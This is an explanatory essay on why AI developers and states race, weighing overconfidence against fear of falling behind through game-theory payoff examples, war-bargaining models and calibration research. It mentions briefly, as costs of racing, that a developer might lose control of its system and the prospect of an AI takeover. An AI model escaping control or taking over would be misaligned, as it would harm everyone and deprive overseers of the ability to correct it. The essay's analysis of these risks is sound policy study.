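# Whether AI racing is driven more by overconfidence or by fear of falling behind

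## What is the disagreement about why AI developers race?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or governments speed up AI development, or cut precautions, in order to be ahead of a rival. By this definition, a laboratory is racing if it hurries because another laboratory might get there first, but not if it hurries only because it wants a cancer drug sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a similar test for the most ambitious kind of race, the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does at least as well as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

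Many of the people racing to build AI call the race dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down and warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at its competitor OpenAI, wrote that no lab had made enough progress on monitoring its systems, or on alignment (making AI act as its designers intend), to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

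One explanation for why AI developers race is that they are overconfident. They think they are more likely to beat their rivals than the evidence warrants, so racing looks like a better gamble than it is. The competing explanation is that they fear falling behind. On this account, developers race because they expect to suffer if they hold back and a rival goes ahead, and they may well doubt that they will win.

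### What coming first would bring

For a company, much of the prize is money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of firms racing for market share and investors' cash. He notes that Anthropic, then preparing to go public, was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

States have a larger goal, which writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as superiority great enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions. First, AGI is feasible soon. Second, whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive advantage, because AI labour multiplies economic and technological strength, and military strength follows. Third, a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage. Fourth,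 somebody else is already racing or soon will be. Without the second assumption, they point out, losing would be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the other nations, which might catch up in time. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) quotes President Trump's shorter version of the case, "whoever wins AI wins".

### Why gamble at all?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks gains that large should make people fight less hard over them. He made this argument in a 2018 talk in London and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), whose title refers to futures that almost everyone would prefer to the present.

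If two actors each start with 50 units of resources and the total grows by half, to 150, an even split gives each of them 75. If one takes 90 percent instead, it gets 135 and leaves the other with 15, far less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, to 100,000, an even split gives each actor 50,000. Even if one takes 90 percent, the other still gets 10,000, two hundred times what it started with.

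Drexler also measures the worth of resources on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, because people don't value each additional unit equally. Going from 50 to 50,000 takes about ten doublings, and going from 50 to the full 100,000 takes about eleven, so after a thousandfold expansion, having everything is worth only a tenth more than having half. With growth of 50 percent, taking everything would be worth nearly three times as much as taking half. Drexler suspects that even the logarithmic scale overstates how much people would value the eleventh doubling. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about reaching $200,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million.

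An actor with such preferences is risk-averse. It prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff, because each further gain is worth less to it. For example, a coin flip between getting everything and staying at 50 gives it an expected five and a half doublings, while a guaranteed half of everything gives it ten, even though the two offers average almost the same amount in plain units.

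An attempt at domination is also likely to start a fight, and Drexler finds that this risk gives the attempt a negative expected value. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he gives stylised payoffs for two great powers: 95 to each if they cooperate, 100 to a side that achieves domination, and minus 100 to the side that loses. With these payoffs, an all-or-nothing race beats cooperation only for a side that rates its chance of winning above 97.5 percent.

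Drexler thinks some conflicts would persist despite abundance. Status is relative, so growth can't make everyone richer than their neighbours. He answers that everyone could become richer while the ranking stayed the same, with billionaires building starships and the global poor having orbital spacecraft. He finds power over other people a harder problem and leaves it unsolved. In a note to *Coercive Cooperation*, he also concedes that a five-point gap may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary or reclaiming land a nation considers sacred.

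The need for security weakens Drexler's argument more than any other qualification. Drexler said in 2018 that people object to the wealth of others because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense. A half is worth ten doublings only to someone who can keep it. Drexler believes that AI could build defences good enough for unequal powers to live safely side by side, but in the 2024 essay he mostly asserts this and asks for more work on it. His arithmetic therefore depends on each actor being guaranteed a share of the benefits of advanced AI, whoever builds it first. A company or country that slows down on its own has no such guarantee and can only hope that its rival will slow down too, or will at least be generous after winning.

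### Overconfidence or fear?

The argument that overconfidence drives racing starts from uncertainty. Experts disagree about what the next systems will do, governments do not know what their adversaries have built or stolen, and a technical lead may not turn into a military one. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), also by Drexler, concludes from this uncertainty that no actor today can justifiably have high confidence of winning. Yet under the payoffs above, racing is worthwhile only for a side that is nearly sure of victory. If sides with those payoffs race anyway, they must be more confident than the evidence justifies.

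*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that at most one party can win. This also suggests that overconfidence drives the race. If Washington and Beijing each gave themselves a 70 percent chance of winning, at least one would be overestimating its chances, whatever the evidence. Scholars of war call this mutual optimism. Such mistakes are easy to make about AI because nobody can count it like planes or missiles. Overconfidence also explains rather well why the leader keeps racing even though it has the least reason to be afraid.

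Those who blame fear reply that nobody offered the racers a secure half. Each can choose whether to race or hold back, but can't control what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs as advocates of racing see them. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. An actor facing these payoffs doesn't have to be overconfident to race. It may race even if it expects at best to tie and regrets that the race is happening.

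The racers describe their own position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Fortune (2026) reported. The text, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support, as players in its laboratory game chose unsafe development more often once they had fallen behind.

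The fear of falling behind may be mistaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs they drew up, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and because racing by one side makes the other more likely to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first and none sure what is inside. She argues that many people racing does not show that racing serves them. Both objections count against racing as a policy, but fear may still explain why developers race, because people act on the payoffs they believe they face.

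### Beliefs that are easy to confuse

An actor can be confident of winning without being overconfident. In September 2026, Karpf judged that Anthropic was ahead of the other companies, and Trump said that the United States was ahead of China. Both may well have been right, and an actor with a real lead can reasonably rate its chances high. Showing overconfidence requires both the actor's own estimate of its chances and an independent idea of what the evidence supports, and a boast provides neither. An actor that leads today is also not necessarily likely to finish first, particularly in a field where surprises are common.

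An actor's fear of losing depends on what losing would mean as well as on the odds. A state with a 90% chance of winning can still dread losing if it would mean subjugation, while a company with a 10% chance may hardly mind if second place is still comfortably profitable. So if an actor admits that it will probably lose, explaining why it races still requires knowing what it thinks would happen if it stopped.

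Fears of falling behind also differ. A firm may fear losing customers and funding. A government may fear that a rival with a decisive advantage could dictate to it. Others fear the rival's values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman both tie a more democratic world to democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. These fears would need different remedies. A contractual share of the profits might satisfy the firm, but it would do much less for the government, because a winner strong enough to dominate is also strong enough to stop paying. Money would not satisfy someone who fears the rival's values, who would want a say in what the winner does with its AI.

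One actor can both expect to win and fear falling behind. In July 2026 Trump told an interviewer that the United States was "substantially number one" in AI (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September, asked about tighter checks, he said he was more concerned about losing that lead. He expects the country to win if it keeps racing and fears the result if it stops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes in one sentence that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first and that he believes safe AI is possible. He also combines fear with confidence, but his confidence is about safety, and a developer can be overconfident about its own carefulness without being overconfident about winning.

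Competitors in the same race can also hold different beliefs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states. If both are certain that superintelligence is possible and rate the harm from catastrophe low enough, the state that is behind grows desperate while the leader grows self-confident.

What people say is weak evidence of what they feel. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They suspect that some Americans who warn of a Chinese lead are sincere, while others exaggerate the threat on purpose. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

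### Wanting to win, and seeing no danger

Both explanations assume that actors would settle for a secure share if they believed the right things, but some might not. If they want to be first, or to have power over the others, half of a thousandfold gain is a poor substitute, and Drexler's doublings do not describe their preferences. Neither an accurate forecast nor a trustworthy rival would change their minds.

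Others may not believe in the dangers. Trump said in September 2026 that critics of AI's pace were "bringing up things that won't happen" (quoted in *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). Someone who thinks this has little to lose by racing except money, so their decision to race needs little further explanation. This view also differs from overconfidence about winning, because someone can think AI is harmless and still expect China to build it first.

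The cause of racing matters because overconfidence and fear call for different remedies, and the wrong one can do harm. Information or training that lowers an overconfident leader's estimate of its chances should make it more willing to accept a share, but similar news may push a frightened laggard to race harder. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler warns that a side that believes it is losing could see a threat to its existence and respond in extreme ways, possibly with nuclear weapons. Frightened actors need evidence or arrangements that persuade them they can hold back without a rival overtaking or dominating them. Such reassurance does little to restrain an actor that expects to win and is looking forward to it.

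## How can either belief lead a risk-averse actor to race?

A race is a gamble, and risk-averse actors dislike gambles. Whether such an actor races anyway depends on its odds of winning, what it expects its rival to do, and above all what it gets if it stays out. The worked example below uses hypothetical numbers to show how these factors affect the decision.

In a simple example, two equal rivals hold all of today's resources, and AI multiplies the total by 1,000. Each rival values an outcome by the base-10 logarithm of its resources relative to today, so every tenfold gain adds one point. (Drexler counts doublings, which is the same scale in smaller steps.) An equal split gives each rival 1,000 times what it has now, worth 3 points. Taking everything gives a rival 2,000 times what it has now, worth 3.30 points. A loser keeps only what it has now, worth 0 points.

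### If somebody enforces the equal share

Suppose a treaty or some higher authority guarantees each rival half, whatever the other does. A rival can still turn down its half and race for everything. If its chance of winning is p, racing is worth 3.30p on average, which exceeds the guaranteed 3 only when p is above 3/3.30, or about 91%. An actor that valued every unit of resources equally would race at anything over 50%, so risk aversion raises the threshold by about 41 percentage points.

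If both actors turn down the share, their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 180%, which is extreme mutual optimism. Even if one actor is right that its chance is 91%, its rival must also believe its own chance is 91% when it is really 9%.

Racing takes less overconfidence when defeat is milder. If the winner gets 90% and the loser 10%, winning is worth 3.26 and losing 2.30, and the chance of winning needed to justify racing falls to about 73%. If two rivals both race, their estimates of their own chances still add up to more than 146%, although their true chances can't total more than 100%. So with a guaranteed share, a race between two risk-averse rivals requires at least one of them to be overconfident. Fear of falling behind can't explain the race, because a rival that goes ahead can't take that share away.

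### If nobody enforces it

If the guarantee is removed, each rival decides whether to race without seeing the other's decision. If both hold back, they split the gains equally. If one races alone, it wins everything. If both race, each has its own odds of winning. The table shows one rival's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3.30 | 3.30p (1.65 at even odds) |

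The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard game theory names for these four payoffs. If both sides cooperate, each gets the reward R (here 3). If neither cooperates, each gets the punishment P (3.30p). If only one cooperates, it gets the sucker's payoff S (0) and the side that defects gets the temptation T (3.30).

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gains T − R, which is 0.30. If the rival races, racing too avoids a loss of P − S, which is 1.65 at even odds. Experimenters call the first quantity greed and the second fear. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) found that both help to predict how people play. In this example, fear is more than five times as large as greed because a risk-averse actor places so little value on the second half of a thousandfold gain.

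Trust alone can't stop this race. If an actor believes its rival will hold back with probability q, racing is better than holding back by 0.30q + 3.30p(1 − q). At even odds (p = 0.5), this advantage shrinks from 1.65 with no trust to 0.30 with complete trust. Even an actor certain that its rival would hold back would race to take the other half.

The odds of winning, p, appear only in the table cell where both sides race. Greed, in the experimenters' sense, therefore requires no overconfidence, since a lone racer is certain to win. Fear is the quantity P − S, which measures how much an actor saves by racing when its rival races, rather than how anxious or pessimistic it is. A higher p increases fear because an actor that thinks it can win has more to lose by sitting out a race its rival has joined. If it had no chance of winning, joining would save it nothing.

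Overconfidence also makes mutual restraint look less worthwhile. At even odds of winning, mutual restraint is worth 1.35 more to an actor than mutual racing. If the actor puts its odds at 90%, the difference falls to 0.03. Above 91%, the actor prefers mutual racing and so no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma.

This difference between R and P seems to matter a lot to real players. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 1,993 participants, who played for money and met each opponent only once. The two main experiments changed one incentive at a time. Cooperation rose reliably with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Higher temptation lowered cooperation only when the same people played several games and could compare them. Fear had no systematic effect. *Social Preferences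 and Cooperation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an older experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini. When they raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the other payoffs alone, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%.

The experimental evidence on fear is mixed. A 2018 meta-analysis by Mengel found that fear best explained cooperation in one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed its data using only true prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation also maximised joint earnings, and the effect was no longer significant. *When is the risk of cooperation worth taking?* varied the payoff for mutual defection and did find a role for fear, alongside greed, efficiency and a willingness to cooperate if others do. But none of these players stood to lose more than pocket money. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the strongest driver of rivalry between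 states is what a state stands to lose if it is exploited, and a laboratory can't reproduce the prospect of subjugation. People in these experiments often cooperated even when the payoffs in the table favoured defection, so the table describes incentives but is a poor guide to behaviour.

### If racing is costly

So far we have assumed that racing carries no penalty. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives three reasons why a race to superintelligence would carry one. A nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres before the project finished, the developer might lose control of its own system, and whoever controlled the system might overthrow the government at home. Suppose that an actor that races loses 0.5 points through conflict or accident, however the race ends. On the logarithmic scale, this is like losing about two-thirds of its resources.

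Racing alone is now worth 2.80, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so an actor that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back as well. Any reduction above 0.30 would have had this effect, because racing alone was previously worth only 0.30 more than mutual restraint.

The result is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag, which they all prefer to rabbit, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. A hunter who suspects the others will chase rabbits therefore does better to chase one too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, where there are "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". A stag hunt has only the defensive incentives, so it is stable for both sides to hold back and also stable for both to race.

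How much trust does holding back require? An actor that holds back gets 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, or 3q on average. If it races, it gets T = 2.80 with probability q, and otherwise P, which is now 3.30p − 0.5. Holding back is better when

3q > 2.80q + (1 − q)P,

which rearranges to

q > P / (P + 3 − T).

At even odds, P is 1.15, and the actor will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 85% likely to do the same. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, P is 2.47 and the threshold rises to about 93%. An actor that is 90% sure its rival will hold back would therefore hold back if it judged the race even, but race if it thought it had a 90% chance of winning. The two beliefs reinforce each other, because confidence raises the trust an actor needs to hold back, and an actor that distrusts its rival will race even when it is only modestly confident of winning.

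But an actor whose estimated chance of winning falls from 90% to 50% needs only about seven percentage points less trust in its rival to hold back. If it has 70% trust in its rival, it would hold back only once that estimate fell to about 29%. Below 15%, it would hold back without any trust, because winning would be too unlikely to make racing worthwhile.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, derive a cutoff of the same form for conflict between states. They define mistrust as the chance that the other side is a "bad type" who will attack regardless. Peace is possible only if mistrust is below a cutoff, which falls as the gain from striking first or the harm from being struck first grows. With the payoffs above, at even odds, the cutoff is about 15%, equivalent to the 85% trust above. Even below the cutoff, conflict remains possible if each side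 expects it.

They also find that the order of moves can matter. If one rival decides first, and the other sees its choice and can still join the race in time, the first mover can't win everything by racing, because the other side will race too. Applied to the example at even odds, this lowers the trust the first mover needs from 85% to about 38%, or to about 43% if the second mover mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten. So a good part of the 85% comes from neither side seeing the other's choice before making its own.

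### How much trust is really necessary?

Published models of this choice produce very different results. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* uses illustrative payoffs to each side of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing, and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The paper concludes that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on the assumption that racing is so dangerous that even an uncontested victory is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint, compared with 93% as much in the example above.

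In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the cost of the extra risk, and a stag hunt if the cost is greater. This resembles the switch between the free race and the costly one, but in the RAND model one country still gets AGI first even if neither accelerates, so restraint gives each side an even chance of winning. If a win is worth 3.30, a loss 0, and a lone accelerator is sure to win, that chance is worth 1.65, and the cost of racing must exceed 1.65 before restraint becomes stable. When the two sides split the prize equally, a cost of 0.30 was enough. An agreement to slow down therefore does much less to prevent a race if the rivals don't also agree on how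 to divide the prize.

Who suffers from an accident also matters. In the example, only those who race bear the losses, which fits an expensive arms programme or a laboratory explosion. Losing control of an advanced AI would hurt everybody, including a country that had held back. That harm gives an actor no reason to stay out of a race its rival has already joined, since the actor would suffer it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a shared catastrophe and a nearly winner-take-all prize, and finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player delays.

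### If defeat is worse

The loser in the example keeps everything it has today, but a conquered country might not. Suppose the loser keeps only a thousandth of its present resources, an outcome worth −3.

This change makes racing less attractive with an enforced share, but more attractive without one. With an enforced share, an actor would need win odds above 95% to turn down its half, up from 91%. Without one, at even odds and with no cost to racing, the loss an actor avoids by racing when the other races rises from 1.65 to 3.15, while its gain from racing when the other holds back (greed) stays at 0.30. If racing costs 0.5, an actor must be 93% sure that the other will hold back before holding back itself, up from 85%.

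Fear of losing can therefore make an actor cautious or reckless, depending on whether staying out of the race protects it. A frightened actor is the easiest to persuade not to race if staying out keeps it safe. Otherwise, it will hold back only if it trusts its rival almost completely, however low it rates its own chances of winning. The table shows how much trust is needed under each set of assumptions, with racing always reducing the actor's payoff by 0.5.

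| Assumption | Win odds 20% | Win odds 50% | Win odds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 44% | 85% | 93% |
| Any race costs both sides 0.5 | 77% | 89% | 94% |
| Loser keeps a thousandth of what it has | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| Winner takes 90%, loser gets 10% | none | none | 59% |

The pessimist's column changes most. In the basic example, an actor with a 20% chance of winning needs only fairly weak trust to hold back, because it has little to gain by racing. If accidents hurt everybody or defeat is terrible, even a small chance of winning is worth racing for, so an actor that expects to lose may race unless its trust is quite high.

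How bad defeat is compared with catastrophe is a matter of judgement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which states dislike being overpowered by a rival as much as nuclear war or an AI takeover. It acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. If so, the model makes racing look somewhat less tempting than it is. A logarithmic scale has the opposite problem, because it gives losing everything a value of minus infinity and so can't compare a country's annihilation with anything else.

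### Where the example fails

The bottom row of the table shows how much the results depend on the winner-take-all assumption. If the loser still ends up with 10% of a vastly larger world, two evenly matched rivals have no reason to race, even with no trust between them, because the harm from racing outweighs the gain. An actor might race only if it puts its odds of winning above about 52%, so racing requires confidence and is no longer explained by fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which varies the winner's advantage from none to winner-takes-all, likewise finds that a pause is easier to sustain when that advantage is smaller. However, if the harm from a race falls on both sides, evenly matched rivals again need about 66% trust to avoid racing, even when the loser keeps a 10% share.

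The example also assumes that neither side cares how much the other has. An actor might care because it wants status, or because it thinks being stronger would make it safer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the security motive by having each country value its own capability minus its rival's, weighted by how intense the rivalry is. If the rivals in the example subtract each other's points in full, an equal split is worth 0, victory 3.30 and defeat −3.30. Each would then reject an enforced equal split if it put its chance of winning above 50%. Racing alone would gain 3.30, so deducting 0.5 for racing would not turn the race into a stag hunt. Abundance no longer helps, since a thousandfold increase for both sides cancels out.

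Having more rivals weakens restraint in two ways. First, an actor needs more confidence in each rival. If it needs 85% confidence that nobody will race, and it has five rivals who decide independently, it must be about 97% confident that each will hold back. Second, the gain from taking the whole prize grows. With four equal actors, an equal split is still worth 3 to each, but the whole prize is 4,000 times what one of them has now, which is worth 3.60. That extra 0.60 exceeds the 0.5 cost of racing, so the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. With three actors the gain is 0.48, slightly less than the cost, so restraint barely holds.

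Real rivals also have more than two options and more than one chance to choose. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) gives the United States and China the option of sabotage, and mutual sabotage becomes the dominant outcome of a single round, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated rounds can help. In a model by Abraham and colleagues, countries invest round after round, and restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings high returns in the meantime, because other countries have time to retaliate against one that cheats. If AGI might arrive next month, the threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent.

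### Telling the motives apart

Greed, fear and overconfidence can all lead an actor to race, so we can't tell much about an actor's reasons just from seeing it race. The example suggests four things to look for.

In the stag hunt, an actor that races out of fear will stop if its rival verifiably stops. An actor that keeps racing has some other motive, such as taking the whole prize. This inference holds only if the actor has no other rivals still racing and the rival's stop is hard to reverse. Jervis points out that a state content with the status quo may have new leaders tomorrow, so an actor might keep racing because it fears that its rival will restart.

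Offering an enforced share is a stronger test. A frightened actor should accept at once, because the offer removes the danger. An overconfident one might refuse, but only if it also believes that racing has almost no cost. With a cost of 0.5, racing is worth at most 2.80 even to an actor that is certain to win, which is less than the 3 it would get by accepting. An actor that admits the race is dangerous and still refuses a half share probably cares about relative position, or doesn't believe the share would be enforced. The test also requires that somebody actually made the offer. Jervis cites a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and favoured building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

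News can also reveal a motive. In the basic example, an actor with even odds and 90% trust holds back. If its own breakthrough convinces it that it has a 90% chance of winning, the trust it needs to hold back rises to 93%, so it races. Confidence drives this decision, and it is overconfidence if the breakthrough doesn't justify the 90%. If the actor instead learns of a breakthrough by its rival, its win odds fall to 40% and its trust falls to 60%, because the rival has evidently been working hard. It would need about 80% trust to hold back, so it races out of fear. It races only because its trust fell, since the lower win odds alone would have made it slightly more willing to hold back. An observer should therefore ask whether the news was about how capable the rival is or about whether the rival is racing.

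Finally, an actor may race when it knows it is behind. Overconfidence about winning is a poor explanation if the actor admits that it will probably lose. In the basic example, an actor with a 30% chance of winning races if its trust is below about 71%. Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* took more risks once they were behind, but two unsafe players also earned more per round than two safe ones. Mutual caution was better overall only because the risk of disaster accumulated, and only if that risk could exceed about 13%. So players who became reckless after falling behind may have feared defeat, or they may simply have decided that the risk was worth taking.

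## Do rivals overestimate their chances of winning?

The best-developed theory of how rivals come to overrate their chances is about war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If each side expects to win, each wants terms that the other won't offer, so they fight. The claim that overconfidence drives AI racing extends this theory, known as mutual optimism, to laboratories and governments.

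### How two rivals can both expect to win

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives the winner the whole sum. At even odds, war is worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of victory, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

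Smaller errors don't rule out a bargain here. The war costs the two states $40 in total, so a bargain is possible unless their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 140%. If each state puts its chances at 60%, each expects $40 from a war and they can still settle. If each puts its chances at 75%, each expects $55, so they can't settle. In the earlier example of two AI developers with an enforced share, the threshold was higher because the developers also disliked gambling. It was between 146% and 180%, depending on what the loser keeps.

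Blainey blamed wide differences in rivals' estimates on "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", nationalism, and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men. Fearon points out that this explanation of war relies on irrationality, although many scholars count Blainey among the rationalists. Military analysts might also draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is too complicated for them to work out. If both sides are fully rational, they can disagree only because each knows something the other doesn't, such as how good its troops are or what an ally has promised.

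Secrets alone don't explain a war, because the two sides could share them, agree on the odds and settle. Fearon argues that each side has reasons to lie or keep quiet. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so its rival discounts whatever it says. It may also hide a strength, because an enemy that knows about it can prepare. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50%, provided that it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. The tsar's government made no real concessions, largely because it believed that Japan would not dare to attack.

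AI developers have similar reasons for secrecy. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states close to building superintelligence. Outsiders can hardly observe these states' algorithms and unreleased models. A laboratory may claim a false breakthrough to attract investors, or keep a real one secret. The essay gives more weight to Fearon's other cause of war, the difficulty of committing to a bargain, which has more to do with fear than with optimism.

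If rivals have different information, their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than 100% without any of them being overconfident, because each may be judging sensibly from what it knows.

### What a rival's willingness to race reveals

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that rational rivals would not stay optimistic for long. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they bet on who has the higher number. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1 and a tie pays nothing, but each also pays a small fee to bet.

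Suppose both have rolled a 5. Alice knows she would beat four of the six numbers Bob might have, so she gives herself a 67% chance of winning. Bob does the same. Their estimates add up to 133%, even though neither has misjudged the evidence.

On this simple reasoning, anyone with a 4 or higher should bet. But Alice can work out that Bob will bet only with a 4 or higher, so she can't win with a 4 and shouldn't bet on one. Bob reaches the same conclusion about Alice. Each of them then bets only on a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves the 6s, which always tie, and a tie isn't worth the fee, so neither of them bets.

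Fey and Ramsay prove that private information can't lead two sides into war through mutual optimism if both know that war is wasteful, both must choose it for it to happen, and both can see it coming. Each side should take the other's willingness to fight as a sign that it has underestimated its opponent. The result holds even if leaders reason fairly badly in some ways, such as ignoring unwelcome news or failing to draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. It can fail if leaders start with different beliefs that don't come from different information.

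That exception covers two AI laboratories that each start out convinced their own researchers are better. Neither will learn anything from the other's confidence, because each will regard it as a delusion. Under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions, mutual optimism that persists is therefore a sign of overconfidence rather than of differences in information.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject those assumptions. In their basic model, a state that is content with the present division makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival, which accepts it or goes to war. Suppose that a strong rival would win 75% of the time and a weak one 25%, and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Either kind of rival would accept 65% of the prize, but only a weak one would accept 15%. The low offer leaves the first state with more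 on average unless it thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to be strong. So a state that is optimistic enough makes the low offer, and the two fight if the rival turns out to be strong. In this model, war happens only when both sides are optimistic, and neither has reasoned badly.

Fey and Ramsay would answer that the first state learns from the rejection that it faces a strong rival, so it should improve its offer before any fighting. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this holds only if there are two kinds of rival. With three, the first state can still be hopeful enough after a rejection to make another low offer. They also object that Fey and Ramsay's model lets either side impose a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight.

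Part of this disagreement is about what optimism means. In the numerical example, a state that thinks its rival is 70% likely to be strong gives itself only a 40% chance of winning, yet Slantchev and Tarar's definition counts it as optimistic. If it thought its rival was 80% likely to be strong, it would make the generous offer and keep the peace, even though its estimated chance of winning and a strong rival's would still add up to 110%. In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is not necessary for war and does not always lead to it.

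An AI race fits Slantchev and Tarar's assumptions better on one point, since no developer can end the race by declining to take part. It also differs from the dice game in a more basic way, because a developer that stays out may lose everything. Alice loses nothing by refusing the bet, so if Bob accepts, he must have a high number. A developer may race even with a slim chance of winning, so a rival can learn almost nothing about its odds from its decision to race. Fear of falling behind can therefore keep developers from correcting their overconfidence.

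### What researchers have measured

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several errors. *Overconfidence, Competition Neglect, and Competition Entry* distinguishes overestimating one's own ability from overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than others. People can also be too certain of judgments unrelated to their abilities. Overplacement is the closest of these to overestimating one's chances in a race, but the largest study of government officials measured excess certainty instead.

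For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending defence and intelligence colleges, where officers normally study before or after promotion to colonel. Every official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 such estimates between 2015 and 2023. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

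Friedman scored each official's numerical estimates by their squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. The average was 0.280. Anyone who answered "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. If they had expressed less certainty about everything, 96% of them would have improved their scores.

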